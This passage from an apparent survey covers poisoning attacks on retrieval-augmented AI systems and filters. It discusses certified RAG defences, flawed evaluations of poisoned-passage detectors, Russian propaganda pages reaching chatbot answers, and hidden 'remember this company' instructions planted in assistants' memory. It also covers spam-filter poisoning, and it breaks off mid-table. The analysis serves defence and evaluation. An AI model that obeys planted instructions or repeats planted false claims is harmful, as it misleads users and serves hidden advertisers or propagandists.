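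The guarantee is easiest to derive for multiple-choice questions, where the system takes a majority vote. Suppose it retrieves $k$ passages and the attacker can plant at most $k'$ of them. The planted passages may take any rank, but they push out only the $k'$ lowest-ranked clean ones. The other $k - k'$ clean passages stay, and because the model reads each passage separately, its answers from them don't change.

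Count only those $k - k'$ answers. Let $n_a$ be the number of votes for the leading answer $a$, and $n_b$ the number for the runner-up $b$. The attacker cannot take away any of these votes and can add at most $k'$. In the worst case all of these go to $b$, so $a$ is certain to win if

$$n_a > n_b + k', \qquad\text{or}\qquad n_a - n_b > k'.$$

Suppose a system chooses its answer by a vote across ten retrieved passages, one of which is planted. If six of the clean passages support one answer and three support another, the planted passage can't change the result. If two passages are planted and the eight clean ones split five to three, the attacker could force a tie, so the result is not guaranteed.

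Each planted passage reduces the lead by one, rather than two as in Levine and Feizi's vote, because the count already excludes the clean passages that the attacker pushes out.

Since $n_a$ cannot be larger than $k - k'$, the guarantee is possible only if fewer than half the passages are planted ($k' < k/2$). The condition is stricter in practice, because many retrieved passages contain nothing useful and the ones that support the correct answer must outnumber the planted ones.

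A running system cannot identify which passages are clean, so it cannot count only their votes, but it can use a more cautious version of the rule. If the leading answer is ahead by more than $2k'$ among all $k$ votes, replacing $k'$ planted votes with the $k'$ missing clean ones could not change the winner.

Most questions call for free-text answers, which can say the same thing in different words. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and keeps those whose count reaches a threshold $\mu$. The model then writes a final answer from these keywords alone. Planted passages can add at most $k'$ to any count, so keywords that appear in at least $\mu$ of the clean answers are always kept, and those that appear in fewer than $\mu - k'$ are always dropped. The attacker can only influence whether the keywords in between are kept, so Xiang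 and colleagues try every combination of these and record the worst final answer.

Another version combines the separate runs as the model writes. At each step, it takes each possible next token and adds up the probabilities that the runs give it. No probability can exceed 1, so $k'$ planted passages can raise a rival token's total by at most $k'$.

The main tests used the top ten results from Google Search, with one of them planted. With Mistral-7B, RobustRAG answered 81% of multiple-choice questions about recent news correctly when there was no attack, and 71% were certified, meaning that no planted passage could have made the answer wrong, whatever it contained. When the model had to write short answers to the same kind of question, the keyword version got 71% right, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG, but only 38% were certified. On Natural Questions, it got 61% right and 26% were certified.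 With five of the ten passages planted, the certified share on the short-answer news questions was zero, as the condition requires.

RobustRAG did better against real attacks than the certificates alone would suggest. PoisonedRAG and prompt injection succeeded against it at most 15% of the time, whereas PoisonedRAG succeeded 80% of the time against ordinary RAG on the news questions. Zhou and colleagues later tested RobustRAG with a different model on Natural Questions, and found that attacks succeeded 27% of the time with a single planted passage and 83% of the time when all the passages were planted. They also found that, without an attack, RobustRAG answered 54% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 71% for ordinary RAG. These questions often require facts from two articles, which a model cannot easily combine when it reads one passage at a time.

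*PRA-RAG* (2026), a later method with a proof, samples groups of three passages and combines their numerical representations instead of counting answers.

### Telltale features in the test passages

Most RAG filters reportedly catch nearly all planted passages. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (October 2026), Kumar and Sahaym asked whether filters catch the test passages because of their false content or because of how researchers built them.

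One study examined 21 published evaluations of defences. In at least eight, the planted passages shared a surface feature that came from how PoisonedRAG's released code assembles them and was unrelated to the false claim. Five other evaluations used passages with a different giveaway, such as repeated text or an unusual length. In one of these, word count alone separated planted from clean passages almost perfectly. Two more used other constructions, and the remaining six did not publish enough detail to tell.

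The survey shows how researchers built their tests, but not what each defence responds to. To test this, Kumar and Sahaym took PoisonedRAG's own passages for Natural Questions and removed only the surface feature. The search still found 93% of the passages. They then tested their own re-implementation of RAGuard, a filter by Cheng and colleagues (other systems share the name). Its miss rate rose from 19.1% on the original passages to 76.3% on the altered ones, while it wrongly rejected about 6% of clean passages in both cases. A trivial check for the surface feature alone had caught all the original passages, with a false-positive rate of 2.5%, so a high score on those passages is no evidence that a filter detects anything else.

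TrustRAG's clustering stage worked almost as well without the feature. From sets of five planted and five clean passages, its released code removed 99.6% of the planted passages with the feature and 98.0% without it. But the stage relies on the attacker planting several similar passages for each question, which is another design choice in PoisonedRAG. A high removal rate can also leave the language model with nothing to read. When the clustering stage received only the top five passages, all five were planted for 86 of the 100 questions, and it deleted everything for 84.

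The "ranking" and "deciding" in the title are the two steps of a filter, which ranks passages by giving each a suspicion score and then decides which to remove by applying a threshold. Many machine learning researchers report only how well a filter ranks passages. They use AUROC, the chance that a random planted passage scores higher than a random clean one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

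A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss nearly every planted passage, as Kumar and Sahaym show with a detector of their own. They changed a surface feature of some planted medical passages without altering the false claims. The detector's AUROC was still 0.953, but at the threshold it actually used, it missed 98.6% of the planted passages because nearly all the scores had dropped below that threshold. With the threshold reset to reject 5% of clean passages, it would have missed 32%.

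A threshold can also be so strict that it removes many clean passages. On a collection of financial documents, Kumar and Sahaym's version of TrustRAG's clustering stage missed 0.9% of the planted passages but removed 66.5% of the clean ones. Twelve of the 21 evaluations they surveyed didn't report a false-positive rate for the threshold in use, so readers of those twelve could not have noticed a problem like this.

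The study is small, with 40 test questions per collection and one small encoder, and the researchers re-implemented most of the defences themselves. The RAGuard result is good evidence that the filter relied on the surface feature, but the exact miss rate might differ in a larger system. Kumar and Sahaym don't claim to have a better defence, and an attacker tuned to their own detector got 97.7% of planted passages past it.

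### Comparing four answers to the same question

The other October 2026 study, *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026), examined how researchers count successful attacks. A defence changes many answers, and some may change for the worse. To see changes for better and worse, Dahal and Xiong saved four answers to every question: with and without planted passages, each with and without the defence.

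Let $P$ be the share of questions for which the defence removes the attacker's answer, and $J$ the share for which the attacker's answer appears only when the defence is on. If $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the attack success rates without and with the defence, the net benefit is

$$P - J = r_0 - r_1 .$$

A report that gives only the attacks prevented leaves out $J$.

An adapted version of TrustRAG appeared useless when scored by string matching on 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each. It prevented the attacker's answer in 20 cases and introduced it in 20 others, so the number of successful attacks stayed at 60. String matching counts an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the text, even when the text rejects it.

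Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers themselves. They confirmed that the defence had prevented the false answer in 16 of the 20 pairs counted as preventions, but had introduced it in only 6 of the 20 counted as introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the model had mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it.

String matching worked well enough in the original PoisonedRAG experiments, usually coming within five percentage points of human judgement on Natural Questions. But those systems had no defence and read mostly planted passages. A model that compares conflicting passages is more likely to mention an answer without giving it as its final answer.

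The scoring method can change which of two defences looks better. On Natural Questions with one planted passage, string matching counted 46 successful attacks against TrustRAG and 42 against a version of RobustRAG. When GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim, the counts were 7 for TrustRAG and 20 for RobustRAG. In a blind check of 95 answers, GPT-4o mini gave no definite verdict on 26 and agreed with human reviewers on 64 of the other 69.

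Relying on a simple warning in the prompt is risky. When Dahal and Xiong added an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, the number of answers that endorsed the false claim rose from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions, according to the same judge.

They also tested detectors that examine the search scores of the retrieved passages and block the answer if the pattern looks unusual. One measured the gap between scores and the other measured their spread, both with thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate. On HotpotQA, each caught 59 of the 60 successful attacks with one planted passage, but none of the 96 with five. On Natural Questions, they caught about half of the attacks with one passage and 1 of 92 with five. This is probably because a single planted passage scores well above its neighbours, whereas five planted passages have similar scores, so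 none stands out.

Clustering has the opposite weakness because it works best when there are several planted passages. Using both methods might cover more cases, but it would also produce more false alarms than either method alone.

It is still unclear whether TrustRAG harms ordinary answers. Dahal and Xiong tested it without planted passages on 200 questions from each collection, but the judge could not decide whether 147 of the HotpotQA answers and 139 of the Natural Questions answers were correct. They also adapted the defences to fit a common test system, so their results may differ from those of the original versions.

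### What an evaluation should report

The two studies suggest what a sound evaluation of a RAG defence needs to include:

- how the researchers built the planted passages, and how the results change when they remove each telltale surface feature
- proof that the search still finds the altered passages and that the false claim is still in them
- the miss rate and the false-positive rate at the threshold that the system would actually use
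- separate results for one planted passage and for several
- answers to the same questions with and without the attack, and with and without the defence, including any failures that the defence introduced
- whether each answer endorses the false claim or merely mentions it, with a human check of a sample and a separate count of uncertain cases
- how many ordinary questions the system still answers correctly

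*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a clustering defence also released in October 2026, meets some of these requirements. The team tested it on six language models, including GPT-5, with five planted passages per question. The average attack success rate was 0.8% on Natural Questions, 4.0% on HotpotQA and 8.0% on MS MARCO. They counted successful attacks by string matching, which tends to overcount them, so these low figures are reassuring. They also report that the defence removed between 3% and 10% of clean passages in these tests.

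A bigger concern is that these results come from tests on PoisonedRAG's released passages, the same ones Kumar and Sahaym examined. GuardRAG also removes only clusters of at least three passages, so it can defend against coordinated planting but not against a single false passage.

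## Propaganda and planted pages in the answers of live AI assistants

In the laboratory attacks on retrieval, researchers put passages directly into a document collection. A propagandist or advertiser who wants to influence ChatGPT or Gemini has to publish on the open web, and the page can affect an answer only if the assistant's search selects it from everything else on the subject.

Since 2025, several organisations have questioned live assistants to see how often such pages affect their answers. The organisations' headline figures vary from 5% to about 70%, largely because they asked different questions and counted different things.

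### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material from state media, officials and influencers. It appeared in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified it in 2024 and says that TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea, runs it. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that the network had 150 domains aimed at 49 countries by March 2025. NewsGuard counted 207 provably false claims on those sites.

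The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimates that the network publishes about 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read them. One of the network's English-language sites had 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT, and the network's accounts on X had an average of 23 followers. The nonprofit concluded that the network was probably aimed at AI models, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

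The evidence that propaganda sites with few readers are aimed at AI systems is circumstantial. Some propagandists do have this aim. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But a site with few readers may just be bad at attracting them, and the people who run Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

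### NewsGuard's 33% and the reply

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, including one that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's platform Truth Social. It gave each chatbot three prompts per claim. The "innocent" prompt asked about the claim neutrally, the "leading" prompt assumed it was true, and the "malign" prompt was meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards.

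Of the 450 answers, 33.6% repeated the claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% did neither. An answer that repeated the claim with only a word of caution counted as a repeat. Fifty-six answers, or 12%, linked to Pravda articles.

The audit shows that Pravda's pages were reaching chatbots' answers, but 33% is a poor estimate of what an ordinary user would see. NewsGuard tested only claims that Pravda had published, and a third of its prompts were written to make the chatbots repeat those claims.

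In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for not releasing its full set of prompts and ran a smaller test of their own. They put 13 yes-or-no questions to four chatbots, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda appeared in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used the links to support a false claim.

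They explain the links by data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. If nobody else has written about an alleged weapons laboratory in Armenia, a search for it will return whatever Pravda has published. The results by type of question fit this well:

| Questions | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims that major media had debunked | 96 | 0 |
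| NewsGuard's own claims | 160 | 14 |
| Details found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. This is a good argument against the idea that Pravda has broadly biased chatbots, but a weaker one against targeted planting, because filling a data void is a way to plant a claim. They acknowledge this possibility but doubt that it applies to Pravda, which mass-translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject.

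Propagandists can also create the void. Lawfare cites false stories that Zelensky had bought a villa in Tuscany and a casino hotel in Cyprus. Reliable outlets have little reason to write about a purchase that never happened, so the invented story may be the only one a search finds. NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Crovitz, also blames data voids in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. The two sides therefore disagree less about how the claims get into AI answers than about whether anyone planned for them to.

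In Alyukov and colleagues' study, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a falsehood, but it never linked to Pravda. Those errors may have come from other websites or from Gemini's training, or Gemini may have made them up, so a count of Pravda links is a poor measure of how often a chatbot is wrong.

### Elections in Latvia and Sweden

By far the largest of these studies, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), looked at ordinary election information. The report, written for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, analysed 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Of the Russian-language answers, 34.6% cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8% of English answers and 4.0% of Latvian ones.

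Pravda supplied only 1% of those citations. Most went to openly identified Russian state media and institutions. The rate did not rise before the election, as it might have if someone had been planting pages to influence the vote. It was 20.9% in Russian-language answers about Sweden's election the same year. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that the main cause is how the assistants choose sources in Russian, although Russia's long effort to influence Russian speakers in Latvia makes the effect stronger there.

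Data voids don't explain these citations either, because they were most common on well-documented topics. A likelier reason is that Russian state outlets publish a great deal in Russian on every major subject, so they rank well even when other coverage exists. Using Russian may matter more here than using just any language other than English. For *When Chatbots Surface Russian State Media*, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) tested four chatbots in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, and found Russian state-attributed sources in almost one-fifth of answers about the war in Ukraine. It reported that language made little difference, with rates of 12 in 60 for Spanish and Italian and 9 in 60 for French and German. The subject mattered more, with twice as many such citations for peace talks as for refugees.

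An answer can cite a state outlet and still be accurate. The answers in the Latvian study were generally factual, but the assistants rarely told readers that a source belonged to a state. The number of citations counted also depends on which outlets a study lists. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of answers about global conflicts.

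### Questions built from missing coverage

The highest figure comes from Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). The study deliberately targeted data voids by asking Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely mention. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its 128 answers about contested or false claims, and Mistral did so in 71% of its 128.

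"Repeated" covers very different answers. Asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. This counts as a repeat, but it is close to what a careful journalist would write. Mistral, in one of its answers, simply said yes. Mistral stated the claim as fact in 48% of its repeats, and Claude did so in 28% of its own, which works out at

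$$0.71 \times 0.48 \approx 34\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.70 \times 0.28 \approx 20\%$$

of all their answers on these claims. Those are better measures of how often a reader would be misled, and they are still high.

The answers were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, its replies ranged from saying there was no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact. Claude sometimes searched the web without citing sources. A study that counts only links would miss those cases, so the researchers had to read Claude's text to work out which sources it had used.

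In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a test of how five AI models respond to claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation calls itself a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, set it up, and the EU and the US have sanctioned it. The researchers questioned the models in English, French and German about 50 claims from ten of its articles, including one that Ukraine was using dead soldiers in meat products. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, gives the total as 3,000 answers. According to Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, 16.6% endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

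These rates may not apply to current consumer products. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that the model tested had been retired and was a version for developers, never the public version of ChatGPT. Mistral likewise said that the raw model in the study differs from its finished assistant.

Miller, who co-wrote the Demos study, also argues that the foundation set up its websites to attract AI systems, citing the 98% of checked pages that gave crawlers unlimited permission to extract text. This is weak evidence of intent. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* points out that a standard plugin for the publishing software WordPress grants the same permission by default, and that the Demos page announcing the report also grants it.

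### Why the figures differ so much

Another test, in July 2026, left out the malign prompts. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard supplied 15 recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran, and the researchers asked six chatbots one neutral and one leading question about each. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. The milder questions explain only part of the improvement over the earlier 48%, because the claims and chatbots also differed from those of 2025.

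| Study | Questions | What the figure counts | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Pravda's false claims, with some prompts seeking misinformation | Repeated the claim | 33.6% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Neutral, on both well-known and obscure claims | Supported the claim | 5% |
| Miller and colleagues at Demos | One sanctioned group's claims | Served the group's aims | 16.6% |
| NPR | Recent state falsehoods, neutral and leading | Did not clearly debunk the claim | About 25% |
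| Global Disinformation Index | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeated the claim, with or without a caveat | About 70% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvia's election, in Russian | Cited a hostile-state source | 34.6% |

The effect of the questions is simple arithmetic. If a share $w_j$ of the questions is of type $j$, and chatbots fail on a share $r_j$ of those, the overall failure rate is

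$$R = \sum_j w_j r_j .$$

Whoever writes the questions sets the weights $w_j$. In Alyukov and colleagues' test, 8% of answers linked to Pravda. For the same chatbots, the figure would have been zero if the questions had covered only the well-known claims, and 12.5% if they had covered only details from Pravda stories.

Nobody outside the AI companies knows the $w_j$ for real users. Google complained that NPR's questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. That may well be true, and Google has the data to check. Alyukov and colleagues ask companies to publish summaries of what people actually ask. Until they do, these studies can show which kinds of question are risky but not how often people get a misleading answer.

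NPR's comparison with ordinary search avoids part of this difficulty, because NPR put the same questions to chatbots and search engines. It counted a search engine as failing only when every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots left the claims unchallenged less often than the search engines did, but the AI summaries at the top of search pages did so more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the false claims, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. A person who avoids chatbots for fear of propaganda may therefore do worse with ordinary search.

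### Blocking known sites

If assistants find propaganda by searching, an exclusion list could keep known propaganda sites out of the results. NewsGuard doubted in its 2025 audit that this would be enough, because the Pravda network keeps adding domains and its stories also appear on the sites it copies from.

The only direct test among these studies supports that doubt. Global Disinformation Index researchers ran Claude with and without an exclusion list of 191 sites and compared 34 matched answers. The search results included those sites in 30 cases without the list and in one case with it. Yet the number of answers agreeing with the claim hardly differed, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other, perhaps because other sites carried the same claims. The test was too small to rule out a change of ten percentage points in either direction, so it doesn't show that exclusion lists are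 useless.

Both the Global Disinformation Index and NewsGuard have a commercial interest in the answer. A wiki article, *Global Disinformation Index*, lists companies that license the group's exclusion list among its funders. NewsGuard launched a paid service to protect AI models from foreign influence alongside its Pravda audit. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) says that its filters "completely" detoxified affected models, but NewsGuard sells these filters and there is little independent evidence for the claim.

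Blocking material from sanctioned outlets is feasible, since Meta AI refused to supply it in a test by Reporters Without Borders. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that the organisation asked chatbots directly for material from RT and Sputnik, which the EU has sanctioned. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied it, and Gemini and Mistral's assistant did so after repeated requests.

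### Effects on search and on training

NewsGuard's 2025 report describes two ways Pravda could influence chatbots, by getting its pages into their search results and by filling their training data with its text. The audit provides evidence only for the first, because a link to a Pravda article shows that the chatbot found the article by searching, regardless of what the model had learned in training.

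The timing of some claims also suggests that they came from search, as in the DuckDuckGo case. Russian state media reported the capture of Volnoye in July 2026, and the chatbots repeated it within weeks. NewsGuard's yearly figures fit this explanation. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, the share of answers repeating false claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, as chatbots gained live web access and stopped declining to answer. Because they had declined 31% of the questions in 2024, the failure rate among questions they did answer rose from about 26% ($0.18/0.69$) to 35%. Roughly half of the overall increase therefore came from answering more questions.

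None of these studies isolates an effect on training, which would require tests with web search switched off. flyingpenguin makes the same objection to the Demos study, because the models it tested might have repeated some of the foundation's claims that they had learned in training.

Some of this text may still get into training data. At an assumed average of 500 tokens per article, a year of Pravda's output would be 1.8 billion tokens, or about 0.016% of an 11-trillion-token corpus if developers kept every article. That is a larger share than the 0.001% of vaccine misinformation in the medical experiment, but the comparison is loose because Pravda's articles cover thousands of subjects and filters would remove many of the articles. Some claims can also get in through Wikipedia, which developers value as training text. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and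 X* found that Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly used Pravda sites as sources.

Reliable publishers may be making the imbalance worse by turning AI crawlers away. The Living Library's *Is Misinformation More Open?* summarises a study in which reputable sites disallowed an average of 15.5 AI crawlers, while misinformation sites disallowed fewer than one. The share of reputable sites blocking AI crawlers rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. These publishers have good reasons to protect their work, but if true and false statements compete in training, as Churina and colleagues' experiments suggest, withholding accurate text makes models more likely to learn false claims.

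The most suggestive evidence that propaganda affects what models learn in training concerns state-controlled media rather than covert networks. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese than in English, with a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. The researchers attribute this to state control of the media. A government that controls most of what people publish in a language may not need to plant pages to influence models.

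### Commercial planting

Companies have at least as much reason as governments to influence AI answers, and an industry helps them do it legally. Its work, called generative engine optimisation, adapts search engine optimisation methods so that AI assistants find and cite a client's pages. Miller counts more than 50 firms in a market worth about $1 billion in 2025, and worries that propagandists could use the same skills.

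Much of this is ordinary marketing, but some of it is deception. In February 2026, a BBC reporter tried planting invented pages after hearing how easily people could make chatbots spread lies. The BBC reported in *The AI at Google is being manipulated* (2026) that it had found ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews giving manipulated answers on subjects as serious as health and personal finance. By May, Google and other companies were trying to fix the problem. In June, 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* (2026) described research in which snippets as short as 13 words on sites such as Reddit were often enough to influence AI search agents. Answers about small companies and obscure products are probably the most vulnerable, because a few invented reviews may be all there is to find.

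Other companies target an assistant's memory, the notes it keeps about a user and consults in later conversations. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites that open the user's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary but also contains a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such instructions from 31 companies in 14 industries. Some worked better than others, and the count doesn't measure how many users they affected.

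This is closer to prompt injection than to poisoning a document collection, but the effect can outlast the conversation. The planted note is stored in one user's account, so neither an exclusion list for web searches nor retraining the model would remove it. The user can delete it, but only after finding it.

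## Poisoning probabilistic models: a spam filter and a Bayesian analysis

Most of the systems described so far give wrong answers as confidently as right ones. A probabilistic model can indicate how uncertain it is, so one might expect it to resist bad data better, or at least to become less certain when given such data. Spam filters are a good first test of this because they learn from whatever strangers send, and some can label a message "unsure".

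### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes is an open-source spam filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times by 2008. It learns from messages already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. It splits each message into words, gives every word a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam), and combines these into a score for the whole message.

Let $N_S$ and $N_L$ be the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_L(w)$ the numbers of each that contain the word $w$. The raw score is

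$$p(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_L(w)/N_L}.$$

This is unreliable for rare words. A word that has appeared once, in a spam message, gets a score of 1, although one message proves very little. SpamBayes therefore mixes the raw score with a prior guess $x$:

$$f(w) = \frac{s\,x + n\,p(w)}{s + n},$$

where $n$ is the number of training messages that contain the word and $s$ is the weight of the guess. With the usual starting values, $x = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, a word seen in one spam message scores 0.75 and a word seen in ten scores 0.95.

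Robinson derived this formula in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem* (2003) by treating each word as a coin that may be biased. Each message containing the word is a toss, and spam counts as heads. The score $f(w)$ is the posterior mean of the coin's probability of heads, given those tosses.

The next step is to combine the words. An earlier scheme multiplied their odds, as if each word were independent evidence. According to SpamBayes' *Background Reading*, this nearly always produced a score close to 0 or 1, even when it was wrong. Robinson proposed a statistical test devised by R. A. Fisher. For $n$ words with scores $f_1, \dots, f_n$, the filter calculates

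$$H = 1 - F_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_{i} \ln f_i\Big), \qquad S = 1 - F_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_{i} \ln (1-f_i)\Big), \qquad I = \frac{1 + H - S}{2},$$

where $F_{2n}$ is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom. $H$ is close to 0 when many words are typical of legitimate mail, and $S$ is close to 0 when many are typical of spam. If both are small, the evidence conflicts and the final score $I$ is near 0.5. By default, SpamBayes accepts a message with a score up to 0.15, classes it as spam above 0.9, and answers "unsure" in between.

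Suppose a message has three words that score 0.99 and two that score 0.01. Multiplying the odds gives 99 to 1 in favour of spam, or a score of 0.99. Fisher's method gives $H \approx 0.047$ and $S \approx 0.002$, so $I \approx 0.52$, and the filter classifies the message as "unsure". That is the better result, since the message might be from a friend forwarding some spam to complain about it. In *How low can you go?*, a post to the project's mailing list, Peters (2003) wrote that the change had turned the old scheme's "spectacular failures" into solid "unsure" answers.

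So the filter's uncertainty was useful on ordinary mail. But the messages it was uncertain about were hard to classify only by chance, and nobody had tampered with the scores.

### Teaching the filter that ordinary words are spam

Researchers had begun testing deliberate tampering by 2004. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a study by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The share of messages classed as spam that were actually spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in the other.

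Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). Their attacker can only send email. The victim, an organisation that retrains its filter regularly, correctly labels the attacker's messages as spam. But the messages are full of words that also appear in ordinary mail, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam. Once it filters out enough legitimate mail, users may switch it off, and then they see all the spam.

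The scoring formula shows why a few messages can have such a large effect. Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a client's name appears in 20 of the legitimate ones and no spam. The name scores 0.02, which is strong evidence that a message is legitimate. Now add 101 spam messages that all contain the name. It then appears in 2% of spam and 0.4% of legitimate mail, so its score rises to 0.83. The prior guess hardly affects this score, because it has the weight of one message against 121. The guess keeps scores from becoming extreme when data are scarce, but it doesn't protect the filter when an attacker supplies plenty of false data.

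The filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail when 101 attack messages, about 1% of the total, were added to 10,000 others. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes a later test that used inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% contamination, and separated the messages marked "unsure" from those lost as spam.

| Legitimate mail | Accepted | Marked "unsure" | Classed as spam |
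|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Attack with common words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Same attack, with harmful messages rejected | 95% | 4.6% | 0.3% |

The "unsure" label reduced the attack's damage. More than half of the messages that the filter failed to accept were marked "unsure" rather than spam, and an administrator tracking the share of "unsure" mail would have seen it rise from 2.5% to 29%. But the filter still classed almost a quarter of legitimate mail as spam, with scores above 0.9. Nelson and colleagues also consider an "unsure" verdict on legitimate mail nearly as bad as losing it, because the user has to go through those messages by hand.

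The figure of 1% understates the size of the attack because the attack messages were extremely long. At 2% contamination, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other mail. At 1%, they would have made up about three-quarters of the words in the training data. An administrator who looked at message length would probably have noticed them.

A targeted version of the attack needs far fewer words. The attacker wants to block one future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and guesses some of the words it will contain. With 1% of the training data contaminated and half the words guessed, the filter accepted only 5.8% of the targeted messages, marked 71% as "unsure" and classed 23% as spam.

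### Rejecting messages that do harm

Nelson and colleagues also proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. Before adding a new message to the training data, the defender trains one small filter with it and another without it, then tests both on mail whose correct labels are known. If the new message makes the filter noticeably worse, the defender discards it. In a first small test, the defence caught every message from the common-word attacks and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages.

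In their larger test, Barreno and colleagues found that the defence still caught all of those attack messages, which restored the filter to 95% accuracy on legitimate mail. It also rejected about 3% of harmless messages. Without an attack, this lowered the share of legitimate mail accepted from 97% to 95%, but raised the share of spam caught from 80% to 87%, apparently because training on some ordinary spam confuses the filter. The main drawback was that training took roughly a hundred times as long, although the researchers had not tried to make their software efficient.

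The defence did much less against targeted attacks. It caught 7% to 25% of the attack messages, depending on how many of the target's words the attacker guessed. When the attacker guessed half, the defence raised the share of targeted messages accepted only from 5.8% to 19%. An attack message that harms one future email has little effect on how the filter classifies the mail used for testing, just as a planted medical falsehood has little effect on general exam scores.

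A second defence chose the filter's thresholds from the training data instead of fixing them in advance, so an attack that raised all the scores would raise the thresholds too. With this defence, the filter never classed legitimate mail as spam. But even at 1% contamination it marked almost all spam as "unsure", so users would have had to sort it themselves.

### Forty false tails

SpamBayes is an imperfect test of Bayesian reasoning because only its word scores are Bayesian. Robinson says that the combined score is not a true probability. A coin gives a cleaner test because the exact posterior is easy to calculate.

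Let $\theta$ be the chance that the coin lands heads, and start with a uniform prior, under which every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the posterior mean and standard deviation are

$$m = \frac{h+1}{n+2}, \qquad \text{sd} = \sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n+3}}.$$

Suppose 100 honest tosses give 60 heads and 40 tails, and an attacker then adds 40 tails that never happened.

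| Data | Plain frequency of heads | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 heads, 40 tails | 0.600 | 0.598 | 0.048 | 98% |
| 60 heads, 80 tails | 0.429 | 0.430 | 0.041 | 5% |

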